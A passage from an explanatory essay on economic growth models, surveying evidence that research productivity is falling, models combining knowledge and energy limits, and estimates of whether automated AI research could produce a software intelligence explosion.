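Guzey and colleagues point out an inconsistency in the study. It measures medical progress in years of life gained, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a fixed amount each year, but it measures crop progress in percentages, although yields also rose by fixed amounts. The size of the decline in research productivity in medicine therefore isn't comparable with the decline in chips. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the study, questions why exponential growth should be the benchmark. It is the right benchmark for a Singularity, which requires growth to be at least exponential. For that purpose, it matters little whether ideas are harder to find or each one adds a smaller percentage.

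Guzey and colleagues also object that progress within one technology always slows eventually, while new technologies emerge. A study of vacuum tubes, for example, would have missed the transistor. Bloom and colleagues rely on data for the whole economy because it should capture such shifts. But they measure new ideas across the economy by growth in total factor productivity (the Solow residual), which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation.

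*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) raises a more basic doubt about whether research drove American productivity growth. Bloom and colleagues assume that more research produces more growth, and since growth didn't speed up, they infer that ideas became harder to find. But the record would look the same if research had little to do with productivity. The raw data don't particularly support the view that a growing number of researchers drove productivity growth, so the estimate of r = 0.32 depends on assuming that they did.

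Earlier studies, many of which used patents to measure new ideas, gave very different results. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates of the exponent on existing knowledge (1−β here) that range from 0.02 to 1.44. Bloom and colleagues' figure would be −2.1. At 1.44, β is negative and discoveries make further discoveries easier.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and extra research still brought at least as many extra patents as before. But firms' average growth declined after allowing for growth in their patenting. Asterisk reports from an earlier version of the study that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50% after 1977 (though the true change could be zero) and that the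 ratio for breakthrough patents tripled. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

Asterisk concludes that the problem lies in markets. Productive firms take less business from unproductive ones than they used to, and firms that fall behind are less likely to catch up with the leaders. In this account, a good invention spreads less widely than it once would have. But the stock market value of the average patent has also fallen, which could mean either that markets reward good ideas less or that the ideas are worth less. It is hard to tell which from patent data, partly because a firm can divide one invention among several patents, which lowers the average value per patent.

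Even if Fort and colleagues are right, growth may still require ever more research. In their data, faster growth in patenting goes with faster productivity growth. If the first causes the second, a firm that files the same number of patents every year will not keep growing as fast as one that files more each year. The two studies differ more on what additional researchers could achieve now. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains that, on Bloom and colleagues' account, the obvious remedy is to add many AI researchers. If the problem is instead that firms have yet to adopt existing inventions, adding those researchers would help much less, and neither energy nor knowledge would be the immediate limit.

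According to Nintil, a blog on science and technology, a 2020 study by Böing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find. There is therefore fairly good evidence that research effort needs to grow, but not that the value of 3.1 is correct.

### More combinations than anyone can test

The economist Martin Weitzman doubted that the supply of possible ideas could run short. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), he compared invention to plant breeding, where breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones and then cross those in turn. N ideas form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many ideas form about a hundred times as many pairs.

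Suppose we start with 100 ideas, one pair in a hundred is useful, and researchers test every new pair in each round.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Pairs to test | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 6,225 | 62 |
| 3 | 212 | 11,191 | 112 |
| 4 | 324 | 29,960 | 300 |
| 5 | 624 | 142,050 | 1,420 |
| 6 | 2,044 | 1,893,570 | 18,936 |

In the sixth round, the number of ideas grows more than tenfold, but researchers must run nearly 400 times as many tests as in the first. If they can run only 5,000 tests per round, they find about 50 new ideas each time, and growth slows from 50% in the first round to 14% in the sixth.

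Weitzman concluded that the number of possible ideas limits growth at first, but that the limit eventually becomes the resources for turning them into something useful. If an economy spends a fixed share of its output on developing ideas, that spending grows along with output, and growth settles at a steady rate that depends on the share invested, even though the number of possible combinations of ideas explodes.

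The two limits overlap because tests take laboratories, machines, electricity and people's time. Once there are more combinations than anyone can test, adding more would make no difference, while 10% more testing capacity would produce 10% more ideas. Physical inputs would then limit the growth of knowledge. As Ashby argued, though, the hard part is selecting the right candidates. A theory that raised the success rate from one pair in a hundred to one in fifty would produce as many ideas as doubling testing capacity.

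Weitzman's model is compatible with ideas getting harder to find if large successes are rare. If the values of new combinations follow an exponential distribution, the best of a thousand random tries will be worth about 7.5 times the average. The best of a million will be worth about 14.4 times the average, so making a thousand times as many tries doesn't quite double the best result.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed a similar rule for science in *Scientific Progress* (1978). His law of logarithmic returns holds that the number of first-rate discoveries rises only with the logarithm of the total effort:

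F = k·log(C)

In the equation F = k log C, F is the number of major discoveries so far, C is the total effort people have put into science, and k is a constant. If increasing the total effort from 100,000 to one million researcher-years produced a given number of major discoveries, producing the same number again would require a total of ten million. Under this equation, scientists can make major discoveries at a constant rate only if their total effort grows exponentially.

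Rescher's law leads to nearly the same equation as Bloom and colleagues' model. If each first-rate discovery raises technology by a fixed percentage, Rescher's law makes technology proportional to a power of C. The idea production function with λ = 1 gives the same result, with an exponent of 1/β.

Rescher attributed the rising cost of discovery to the need for more powerful equipment. Scientists first learn what they can at the temperatures, pressures and energies they can reach, and must then build instruments that go further. Particle physicists, for example, need larger accelerators to reach higher energies. Discoveries may therefore become harder because each new one takes more energy and machinery. If so, a measured shortage of ideas can be partly a shortage of energy and machinery.

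### Researchers who can be copied

Jones concluded from the equation g = λn/β that, if λ and β are fixed, how fast technology grows in the very long run depends only on the growth of research effort. He called this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the economy produces growth, but its long-run pace depends on population, which most growth models take as given. Moving more people into research would speed up growth permanently in Romer's model, but only temporarily in Jones's.

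Research effort has grown faster than population because a rising share of people work in research, but that share can't exceed 100%. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, in line with population, a β of 3.1 would give growth of 0.3% a year. If population stopped growing, as the UN expects it to in the mid-2080s, growth would fall towards zero.

For most of history, though, growth sped up. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* attributes this to people getting better at finding ideas and putting more into the search, which over the long run has usually outweighed the increasing difficulty of finding them.

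AI could change Jones's conclusion by letting research grow without more people. Romer classed a human skill as rival because it is tied to a body, and teaching a second person addition costs as much as teaching the first. A trained AI system is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, so its skill is nonrival, like a design. Its work is still rival, because each running copy needs its own chips and electricity.

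*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates what this could do to growth, using λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With research effort growing by 4% a year, these values give productivity growth of 1.25% a year. If AI research effort instead grew fivefold every year for a decade after matching the human total, productivity would rise about fiftyfold, as much as in 300 years at the old rate. AI research effort would by then be nearly ten million times larger. Unless better software greatly reduced the computing power each AI researcher needed, the supply of chips and electricity could not keep up.

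Copyable researchers would also restore the old loop in which greater output led to more inventors. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) derives the condition for such a loop to reach infinity in finite time:

r + d > 1

Here d is the percentage by which output rises when every input the economy can produce more of rises by 1%, with technology fixed. With r at 0.32, the explosion requires d to exceed 0.68. At industrial countries' cost shares, capital and energy together give a d of only 0.30, because an economy can't manufacture people. If AI could do all the work that people do, d could approach 1, and even ideas as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues estimate would not prevent the explosion. A fixed energy supply would prevent it only if energy's elasticity rose from 0.05 to at least 0.32.

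## What happens in models that contain both limits?

Energy has a small output elasticity today, but it could rise if knowledge and machines multiplied while the power supply stayed the same. To track such changes, researchers have built models in which knowledge and physical inputs affect each other. The simplest models hold one of these fixed, or let it grow independently, and calculate how the other changes.

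### Computers that arrive from outside

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technology speeds up because each advance provides better tools for making the next. In Sandberg's account, Kurzweil's mathematics comes down to

W' = c·N·W

The growth rate of the world's knowledge (W) is c·N, where c is a constant and N is the supply of computing resources, which Kurzweil assumes will grow exponentially. If N doubles every two years, so does the growth rate. If it starts at 3% a year, it will be 6% after two years, 12% after four and 96% after ten. Knowledge therefore follows a double exponential, the same type of curve that Ord's x·log(x) equation produces, so it never reaches infinity.

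In this model, the growth rate of knowledge depends on the amount of hardware, N. If N stopped growing, perhaps because nobody could build power stations fast enough, knowledge would keep growing exponentially at the rate it had reached. Sandberg asks why N doesn't depend on W, since people who know more should be able to make more computers. Any such feedback raises φ above 1 and turns the double exponential into a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential because he found infinite information unlikely. That is a reason to expect the feedback to stop at some point, but it doesn't justify leaving the feedback out of the model entirely.

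### A fixed budget and better designs

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, made the opposite assumption in 1985. He held spending on AI constant and let better design do the rest:

C' = R·x

x'/x = A·C

C is the size of the computer science community, counting people and AI systems together. R is yearly spending on AI, x is computing power per dollar, and A is a constant. C and x both start at 1, at the moment when machines reach nearly human ability. A larger community improves computers faster, so the same budget buys more AI researchers, who improve computers faster still. Combining the two equations gives

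C' = (A/2)·(C² − 1) + R

Because of the C², the community grows to infinite size in finite time. If computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, A is 0.173. Integrating the equation then gives the dates below, which are slightly earlier than the 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years that Sandberg reports.

| Yearly spending, R | Growth of the community in the first year, at starting prices | Years until infinity |
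|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 21.4 |

Cutting the budget by 99% delays the singularity by only 17 years, so this model is about as knowledge-limited as a model can be.

Solomonoff's equations leave out the cost of electricity, but including it would change the result less than one might expect. If the whole community ran on a fixed power supply and improved the work done per joule as fast as Solomonoff assumed work per dollar would improve, C' would equal A·C², and C would reach infinity in under six years. Fixed power would stop the process only when engineers could no longer make computers more efficient.

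The assumption that improvements never get harder to find matters much more. If we add the β of the idea production function to Solomonoff's second equation and assume no duplicated effort, the equation still produces a singularity only when β is below 1. The estimated β is about 0.2 for transistors, well below this threshold, but 3.1 for the whole American economy.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) leaves out physical inputs. In its model, AI improves at a rate proportional to the intelligence of its engineers, who are people until AI overtakes them. Kendiukhov measures AI by processor speed, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes people start 100 times ahead. AI then catches up after ten years and reaches infinity about two years later. If people started 1,000 times ahead, that date would be only five years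 later.

Kendiukhov accepts that physics limits AI but considers the limits remote enough to ignore. A more immediate problem is that the model's calculation starts from a steady doubling that a fixed team of human engineers would not have produced. The chip industry needed ever more researchers to sustain it.

### A race between recycling and depletion

The political scientist Rein Taagepera (1979) let population, technology and non-renewable resources all change together. In his model, a larger population improves technology faster, up to a certain size, beyond which extra people make little difference. Better technology raises both the speed at which population can grow and the number of people the Earth can support. That number also depends on the fraction

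R / (R + C)

where R is the remaining stock of resources and C is a critical level. While R is far above C, the fraction is close to 1 and people hardly notice the depletion. When R has fallen to C, the Earth can support half as many people as it could with unlimited resources and the same technology. At a tenth of C, it can support one eleventh as many.

Taagepera tried two assumptions about how fast people use up the stock. In the optimistic version, advanced societies learn to recycle nearly everything, so the amount each person uses up rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. In the other version, that amount only levels off. Growth is hyperbolic at first in both versions, and what happens next depends on which threshold society crosses first.

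| What happens first | Result |
|---|---|
| Resources fall to the critical level | Population levels off and then probably declines |
| Recycling becomes effective, or use per person levels off | Hyperbolic growth continues until society crosses another threshold |
| Population becomes large while resources remain | Population grows as a double exponential |

Sandberg notes that the model can shift between these modes very quickly. The same stock of resources could last or run out depending on how early recycling comes. How fast knowledge grows can therefore determine whether a physical limit matters. The model is less relevant to sunlight, because collecting it does not deplete the supply.

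### Cities that must keep innovating

Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues (2007) found a similar race in cities. Measures of wealth and innovation rise more than proportionally with a city's population, while infrastructure rises less than proportionally. A larger city therefore produces more per person and costs less per person to maintain. They described its growth as

x' = (Y₀·x^b − R·x) / E

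Here x is the city's size, Y₀·x^b is the amount of resources it produces, R is the amount needed to maintain one unit of the city, and E is the amount needed to add one. If b is below 1, maintenance eventually uses all the resources and the city stops growing, much as an animal does. If b is above 1, the surplus grows faster than the city, and the equation leads to a finite-time singularity.

Bettencourt and colleagues did not think that a city could reach the singularity. Its growth would need ever more resources, the supply would fall short, and the city would shrink and eventually collapse. An innovation that loosens the limit restarts the process from a larger size, but the next crisis comes sooner. The time between crises is proportional to 1/x^(b−1), where x is the city's size at the start of the cycle.

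Suppose that b is 1.2, the first crisis comes after 50 years, and the city grows tenfold in every cycle. The next four intervals last about 32, 20, 13 and 8 years. The eleventh interval overall lasts six months, and infinitely many crises occur within about 135 years.

Innovation might keep up, because a larger city has more people to look for the next innovation. In the example, each cycle has ten times as many people as the one before and lasts 63% as long, which gives 6.3 times as many person-years for research. If each innovation has to double the level of technology and β is 3.1, each requires 8.6 times as much research as the last, so the city falls behind. With Bloom and colleagues' more cautious estimate of 2.5, each requires 5.7 times as much, and the city keeps up. The example is artificial, but it shows that a growing number of inventors can keep up even as innovations become harder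 to find.

But the number of inventors has to grow. *The gold-rush effect* (Bellina et al., 2026) describes innovation systems in which total output grows exponentially while each participant's productivity stays stable. On this account, innovation speeds up because more people take part. Since human births are falling, the additional inventors would probably have to be machines.

Adding researchers may also help less and less. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research institute Epoch AI, calls this implausible because researchers can divide a problem into only so many useful parts. It still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but probably later. *Efficiency vs Capability in the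 Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly objects that, on the usual assumptions, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Even with enough ideas, people would still need time to put them into use. Aunger estimates that electricity and the oil engine each took about 30 years to change society. A city that needs a new energy system every six months would run short of energy while still building the previous one.

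### Tasks that hold back the rest

Economists who study AI often divide the economy into tasks, as Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones did in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). If every task is essential, the tasks that machines can't do may limit growth, however good machines become at the others. Aghion and his coauthors also showed that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

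Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links" and try to measure how much they matter. They combine tasks with the standard formula and set the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.3. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

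(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth.

To see how automation spread in the past, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list each industry's essential tasks and estimate which ones machines had taken over by each year. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation had stopped spreading in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

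The paper itself calls this a "heroic measurement". If automation spread only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' minimum lead would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1.

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with a β of 3, in which part of each year's output pays for research. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in producing both goods and ideas. They run the model once with the history of private business and once as if all machines improved as fast as computers have.

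| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but the path looks the same for 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

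The figures come from a March 2026 draft. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raised the faster scenario's growth rate in 2040 to 13%.

Between the extremes of permanent human tasks and full automation lies a case in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never gets there. Growth then explodes if a number Φ (capital phi) is above 1. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

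Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity at their tasks + a/(1−σ)) / growth of output

where a is the yearly rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. In private business a is 1.7%, people improve by 0.5% a year and output grows by 3%, so Φ comes out just below 1. With the computer industry's a of 4%, it is about 2. If the rate in private business were 1.8% instead of 1.7%, Φ would be slightly above 1. ChatGPT's estimates are far too rough to tell those apart, so the historical record does not establish which side of the threshold the economy is on.

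The difference would take a long time to show. With Φ at 0.95, economic growth eventually settles at Φ·n/(1−Φ), where n is the population growth rate. If population grows by 1% a year, the economy ends up growing by 19% a year, but only after a very long time. If population stops growing, economic growth eventually falls to zero.

### When energy is the last weak link

Jones and Tonetti's model includes people and machines but no separate supply of energy. Once machines can do everything, output depends only on capital, and the economy can always build more of it. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about the model, predicts that robots will match people at general physical work by around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, it argues, the remaining weak links will resemble energy limits more than human labour,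 and the elasticity that slows growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulations will no longer matter.

That elasticity would no longer describe human bottlenecks, but another elasticity would take its place. The formula for infinite automation works for any input that stays scarce. The table applies it to the automation of software, of cognitive work, and of everything except a fixed energy supply, which starts at 5% of costs.

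| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of costs | Output multiplied by, at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Everything except energy | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 260 |

If σ is about 0.65, as the Swedish estimate suggests, an economy with perfect machines and today's energy supply could produce 260 times as much as now. If σ is 0.3, it could produce less than four times as much. The energy supply is the same in both cases, so maximum output depends almost entirely on σ, which is how far design can substitute for energy. Nobody has measured σ under conditions remotely like these.

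Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds physical limits into a model of the whole economy. Investment pays for chips, data centres, and research on hardware and software. Together these produce effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks and does them more cheaply. Output rises, and part of the increase is reinvested.

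This loop can slow because building capacity quickly costs more than building it slowly, chips approach a limit on efficiency, and computing runs into energy shortages and heats the environment. Users can also add a factor that the economy cannot produce more of, such as land or natural resources.

Users choose the strength of these limits, so the model shows what follows from an assumption about energy, not whether the assumption is right. Epoch AI also left out technological progress outside AI, so automated researchers in the model can improve chips and software but can't invent a cheaper power station. This probably makes energy look like a harder limit than it would be if AI became as good at engineering as the model supposes.

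### Feedback between sectors

Research in one field often helps another. Better software can design better chips, which run more software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors linked in this way and adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

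A simplified version shows how loops that are too weak alone can succeed together. Suppose that AI's research capacity is the product of software efficiency and chip performance, and that AI and people can replace each other in research with σ = 1. Leaving the economic loop aside, the condition for an explosion is then

f₁·r₁ + f₂·r₂ > 1

In each sector, r is the returns to research and f is the weight of AI in that research. Take software with r = 0.9, fully automated. Alone, it contributes 0.9 and progress slows down. Now let AI do just 5% of chip research. If r for chips is 5, as transistor counts suggest, this adds 0.25, and the total of 1.15 is enough for an explosion. (The software figure is only an example, and transistor counts probably overstate the returns.)

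In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which they calibrate to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches one in about 40 years. Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated, while in Jones and Tonetti's model machines take over tasks gradually, at rates drawn from decades of American data.

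The six-year result also depends on the work that AI can't yet do not becoming a bottleneck. If σ in research is below 1, the 95% of chip research left to people limits progress, and AI's contribution shrinks as software improves. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its initial extent. More automation could relieve an electricity shortage only by helping people build power plants faster or use less power.

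In *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, the research group Forethought estimates how likely each loop is to keep AI progress accelerating without help from the others: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Chip production is the most physical loop and gets the highest odds, plausibly because a second chip factory is no harder to design than the first, whereas each software improvement may be harder to find than the last.

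A loop that is likely to accelerate is not necessarily fast. Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when a loop reaches its shortest possible generation time, and a loop that runs through factories probably reaches that point long before one that runs only through software.

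## Could AI improve itself without more energy or chips?

When engineers find a more efficient way to run an AI system, they can install it almost at once on chips the company already owns. Those chips then do more work with the same electricity. If some of that work is AI research, the next improvement may come sooner than the last. In a software intelligence explosion, this feedback would accelerate AI progress through better software alone, without more chips.

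### When would the loop speed up?

The idea production function gives the condition. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research one chip can do in a day, and let C be the number of chips. Once AI systems do all the research, research effort is C·A. Putting this in place of R gives

A' = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

A'/A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

Since C doesn't change, the growth rate depends only on A, which affects it in two opposite ways. More efficient software provides a larger AI workforce, which raises growth through λ. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, which lowers growth through β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, or

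r = λ/β > 1

This r is the returns to research, the ratio estimated at 0.32 for the American economy. In the growth equation x' = g·x^φ, the loop's φ is 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 exactly when φ is above 1.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes nine months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
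|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% longer | 23 months | 12.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 13% shorter | 2.6 months | 4.3 years |

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into 5.8 years. At r = 0.8, efficiency keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

If r is below 1, software efficiency can keep growing exponentially only if the number of chips keeps growing too. When the number of chips grows at a steady rate n, software efficiency eventually grows at n·r/(1−r). For r = 0.8 that is 4n, so 10% more chips a year would support software growth of roughly 40% a year. Most of the improvement would then come from software, but sustaining it would still depend on physical inputs. If r is above 1, software can keep accelerating without any new chips for as long as r stays there.

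### How large is r?

If research effort and efficiency both grow steadily over a period, r is the number of times efficiency doubled divided by the number of times yearly research effort doubled, so it can be calculated without knowing λ or β separately.

Several papers estimate r this way or with related methods, including *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). *Estimating Idea Production* uses the history of chess programs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) looks at several branches of AI and notes that experts disagree widely about the result. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects the estimates and adds a new one.

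| Estimate | Field or data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in various fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

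Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimate for language models, the most relevant of the older ones, has a range entirely above 1, though only just.

These ranges don't capture all the uncertainty, because researchers must also decide what to count as research effort. Tadepalli uses the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. With that figure, the same growth in efficiency would make r 4.4. If we instead count the computing power that companies use for experiments as part of research effort, r falls to 0.8.

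Measures of efficiency differ even more. Tadepalli's figure is a weighted average of the four below, with half the weight on the first. The last column shows what r would be if it were calculated from the growth in company staff and each measure alone.

| What researchers measured | Improvement per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
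| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Computing power needed to recognise images equally well | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on scale | 9% | 0.1 |

The last row comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more when companies use more computing power contributed a factor of 2,700, while changes that help equally at any scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. So part of the apparent improvement in software depended on companies having more chips, and a self-improvement loop with a fixed number of chips could not be expected to repeat that part.

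### More tasks, or more work per chip

The simple condition assumes that AI research is one kind of work that any number of AI systems could share. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do at first. AI progress then consists of gains in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is the amount of work done per chip on those tasks. A better answer for the same computing power counts as a gain in efficiency.

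Without more chips, AI can't keep improving itself just by learning to do more kinds of task. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. If AI learns new tasks but gets no more done per chip, the company's total research can never exceed the work of 2,000 people, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

Efficiency alone isn't enough either. If efficiency rose without limit but AI could do only half the tasks, the people would all move to the other half, and those tasks would limit how much research got done. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, the value that Epoch AI uses in GATE, the company could do at most six times as much research as its people could alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times as much.

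Each kind of improvement therefore has its own returns. Efficiency returns are the number of times the AI workforce doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles. In symbols,

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

where η is the percentage by which efficiency rises when the technology improves by 1%, and μ is the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks shrinks. The smaller of the two returns eventually determines what happens, so an explosion requires both to be above 1.

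Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns is the 1.07 in the table of estimates. Tadepalli estimates capability returns from data gathered by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes in 50% of attempts. The horizon of leading systems has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to more computing power in training.

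Tadepalli converts time horizons into a share of research work by assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. A curve fitted to the lengths of METR's test tasks then implies that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work still left to people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold. But the fit rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting the curve to tasks longer than one hour would cut the returns to about 1.4.

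Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, 200,000 times. Capability returns were above 1 in 85% of the draws and efficiency returns in 56%. Both were above 1 in 49% of the draws, so those draws ended in an explosion.

The 49% is the share of draws that crossed the threshold, not the probability of an explosion, because Tadepalli chose the ranges to span the published evidence rather than to express how likely each value is. The evidence also covers different periods. For example, the staff growth figures mostly start in late 2022, while those for the cost of running models cover only April 2024 to November 2025. Weighting the four efficiency measures differently could change the result a lot, since the share crossing the threshold went from 0% in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

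The model also includes only the computing power used to run AI researchers. It leaves out the chips needed to train new systems and test research ideas, and a shortage of chips for either could stop the loop. Two other simplifications may make an explosion look less likely than it is. In the model, AI never takes over the last human tasks, and judgement better than any human researcher's counts only as an efficiency gain on existing tasks.

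Tadepalli's firmer result is that efficiency is probably the bottleneck, because its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. For a company short of AI researchers, 10% more chips help exactly as much as 10% more efficient software, so extra hardware could relieve the shortage that this model makes most likely. But a single purchase of chips would not change r, so if r were below 1, the company would have to keep adding chips.

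### How fast could it go?

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that the pace of AI progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

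The estimate applies only after AI has fully automated AI research. It also assumes that r stays between 1.2 and 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill's central estimates suggest, and that nothing else slows progress. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

The date depends on how long the first doubling takes, as well as on r. In the example with λ = 0.6, r = 1.5 and a first doubling in nine months, the pace would take about five years to rise tenfold. For it to rise that much in a year and a half, the first doubling would have to take less than three months. Full automation might make the first doubling that fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands.

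For progress to become ten times faster in that example, software must also become 100,000 times more efficient while r stays at 1.5. All the estimates of r come from past progress, and nobody knows whether r would hold over such a large improvement. If less effort were duplicated (a higher λ), the loop would reach the same pace after a much smaller gain in efficiency.

Chan and colleagues consider several other things that could slow the loop, including a shortage of data. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems already learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. This may work less well in fields such as biology, where checking an answer can require a slow and expensive experiment. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent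 an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines several versions of the data problem and concludes that a lack of data would slow an explosion but probably not stop it.

Training time is harder to avoid. A large training run can take three months or more, which allows about four a year. Software efficiency now rises about 2.5-fold a year. To fit ten years of that progress into one, each run would have to produce a system roughly ten times as efficient as the last. Companies could keep improving the same system after its main training, or shorten training as software gets better, but Chan and colleagues find it unclear how far either method can go.

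Training time is an example of what Ord calls generation time, the time one round of a feedback loop takes. Feedback loops in AI run at very different speeds. An AI system can revise the program that directs its own work in seconds, while a better method for the main training takes months to have an effect, and a successor to today's chip-making machines would take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the whole process, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

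Ord thinks it plausible that progress will be exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential as AI takes over and generation times shrink. Once generation times can shrink no further, progress would be exponential again, but at a much higher rate, until the technology approaches some ceiling. The acceleration in this sequence is temporary, but it could still be dangerous. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

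An explosion would also be hard to recognise while it was happening. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would still never reach infinity. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future course of growth. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but r could later rise or fall.

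Ord adds that models based on efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. Companies could also use the loop to make AI more intelligent, so the models may understate what would happen. But unlimited efficiency would not necessarily produce a system that was good at everything, particularly in fields where nobody can reliably score its answers.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

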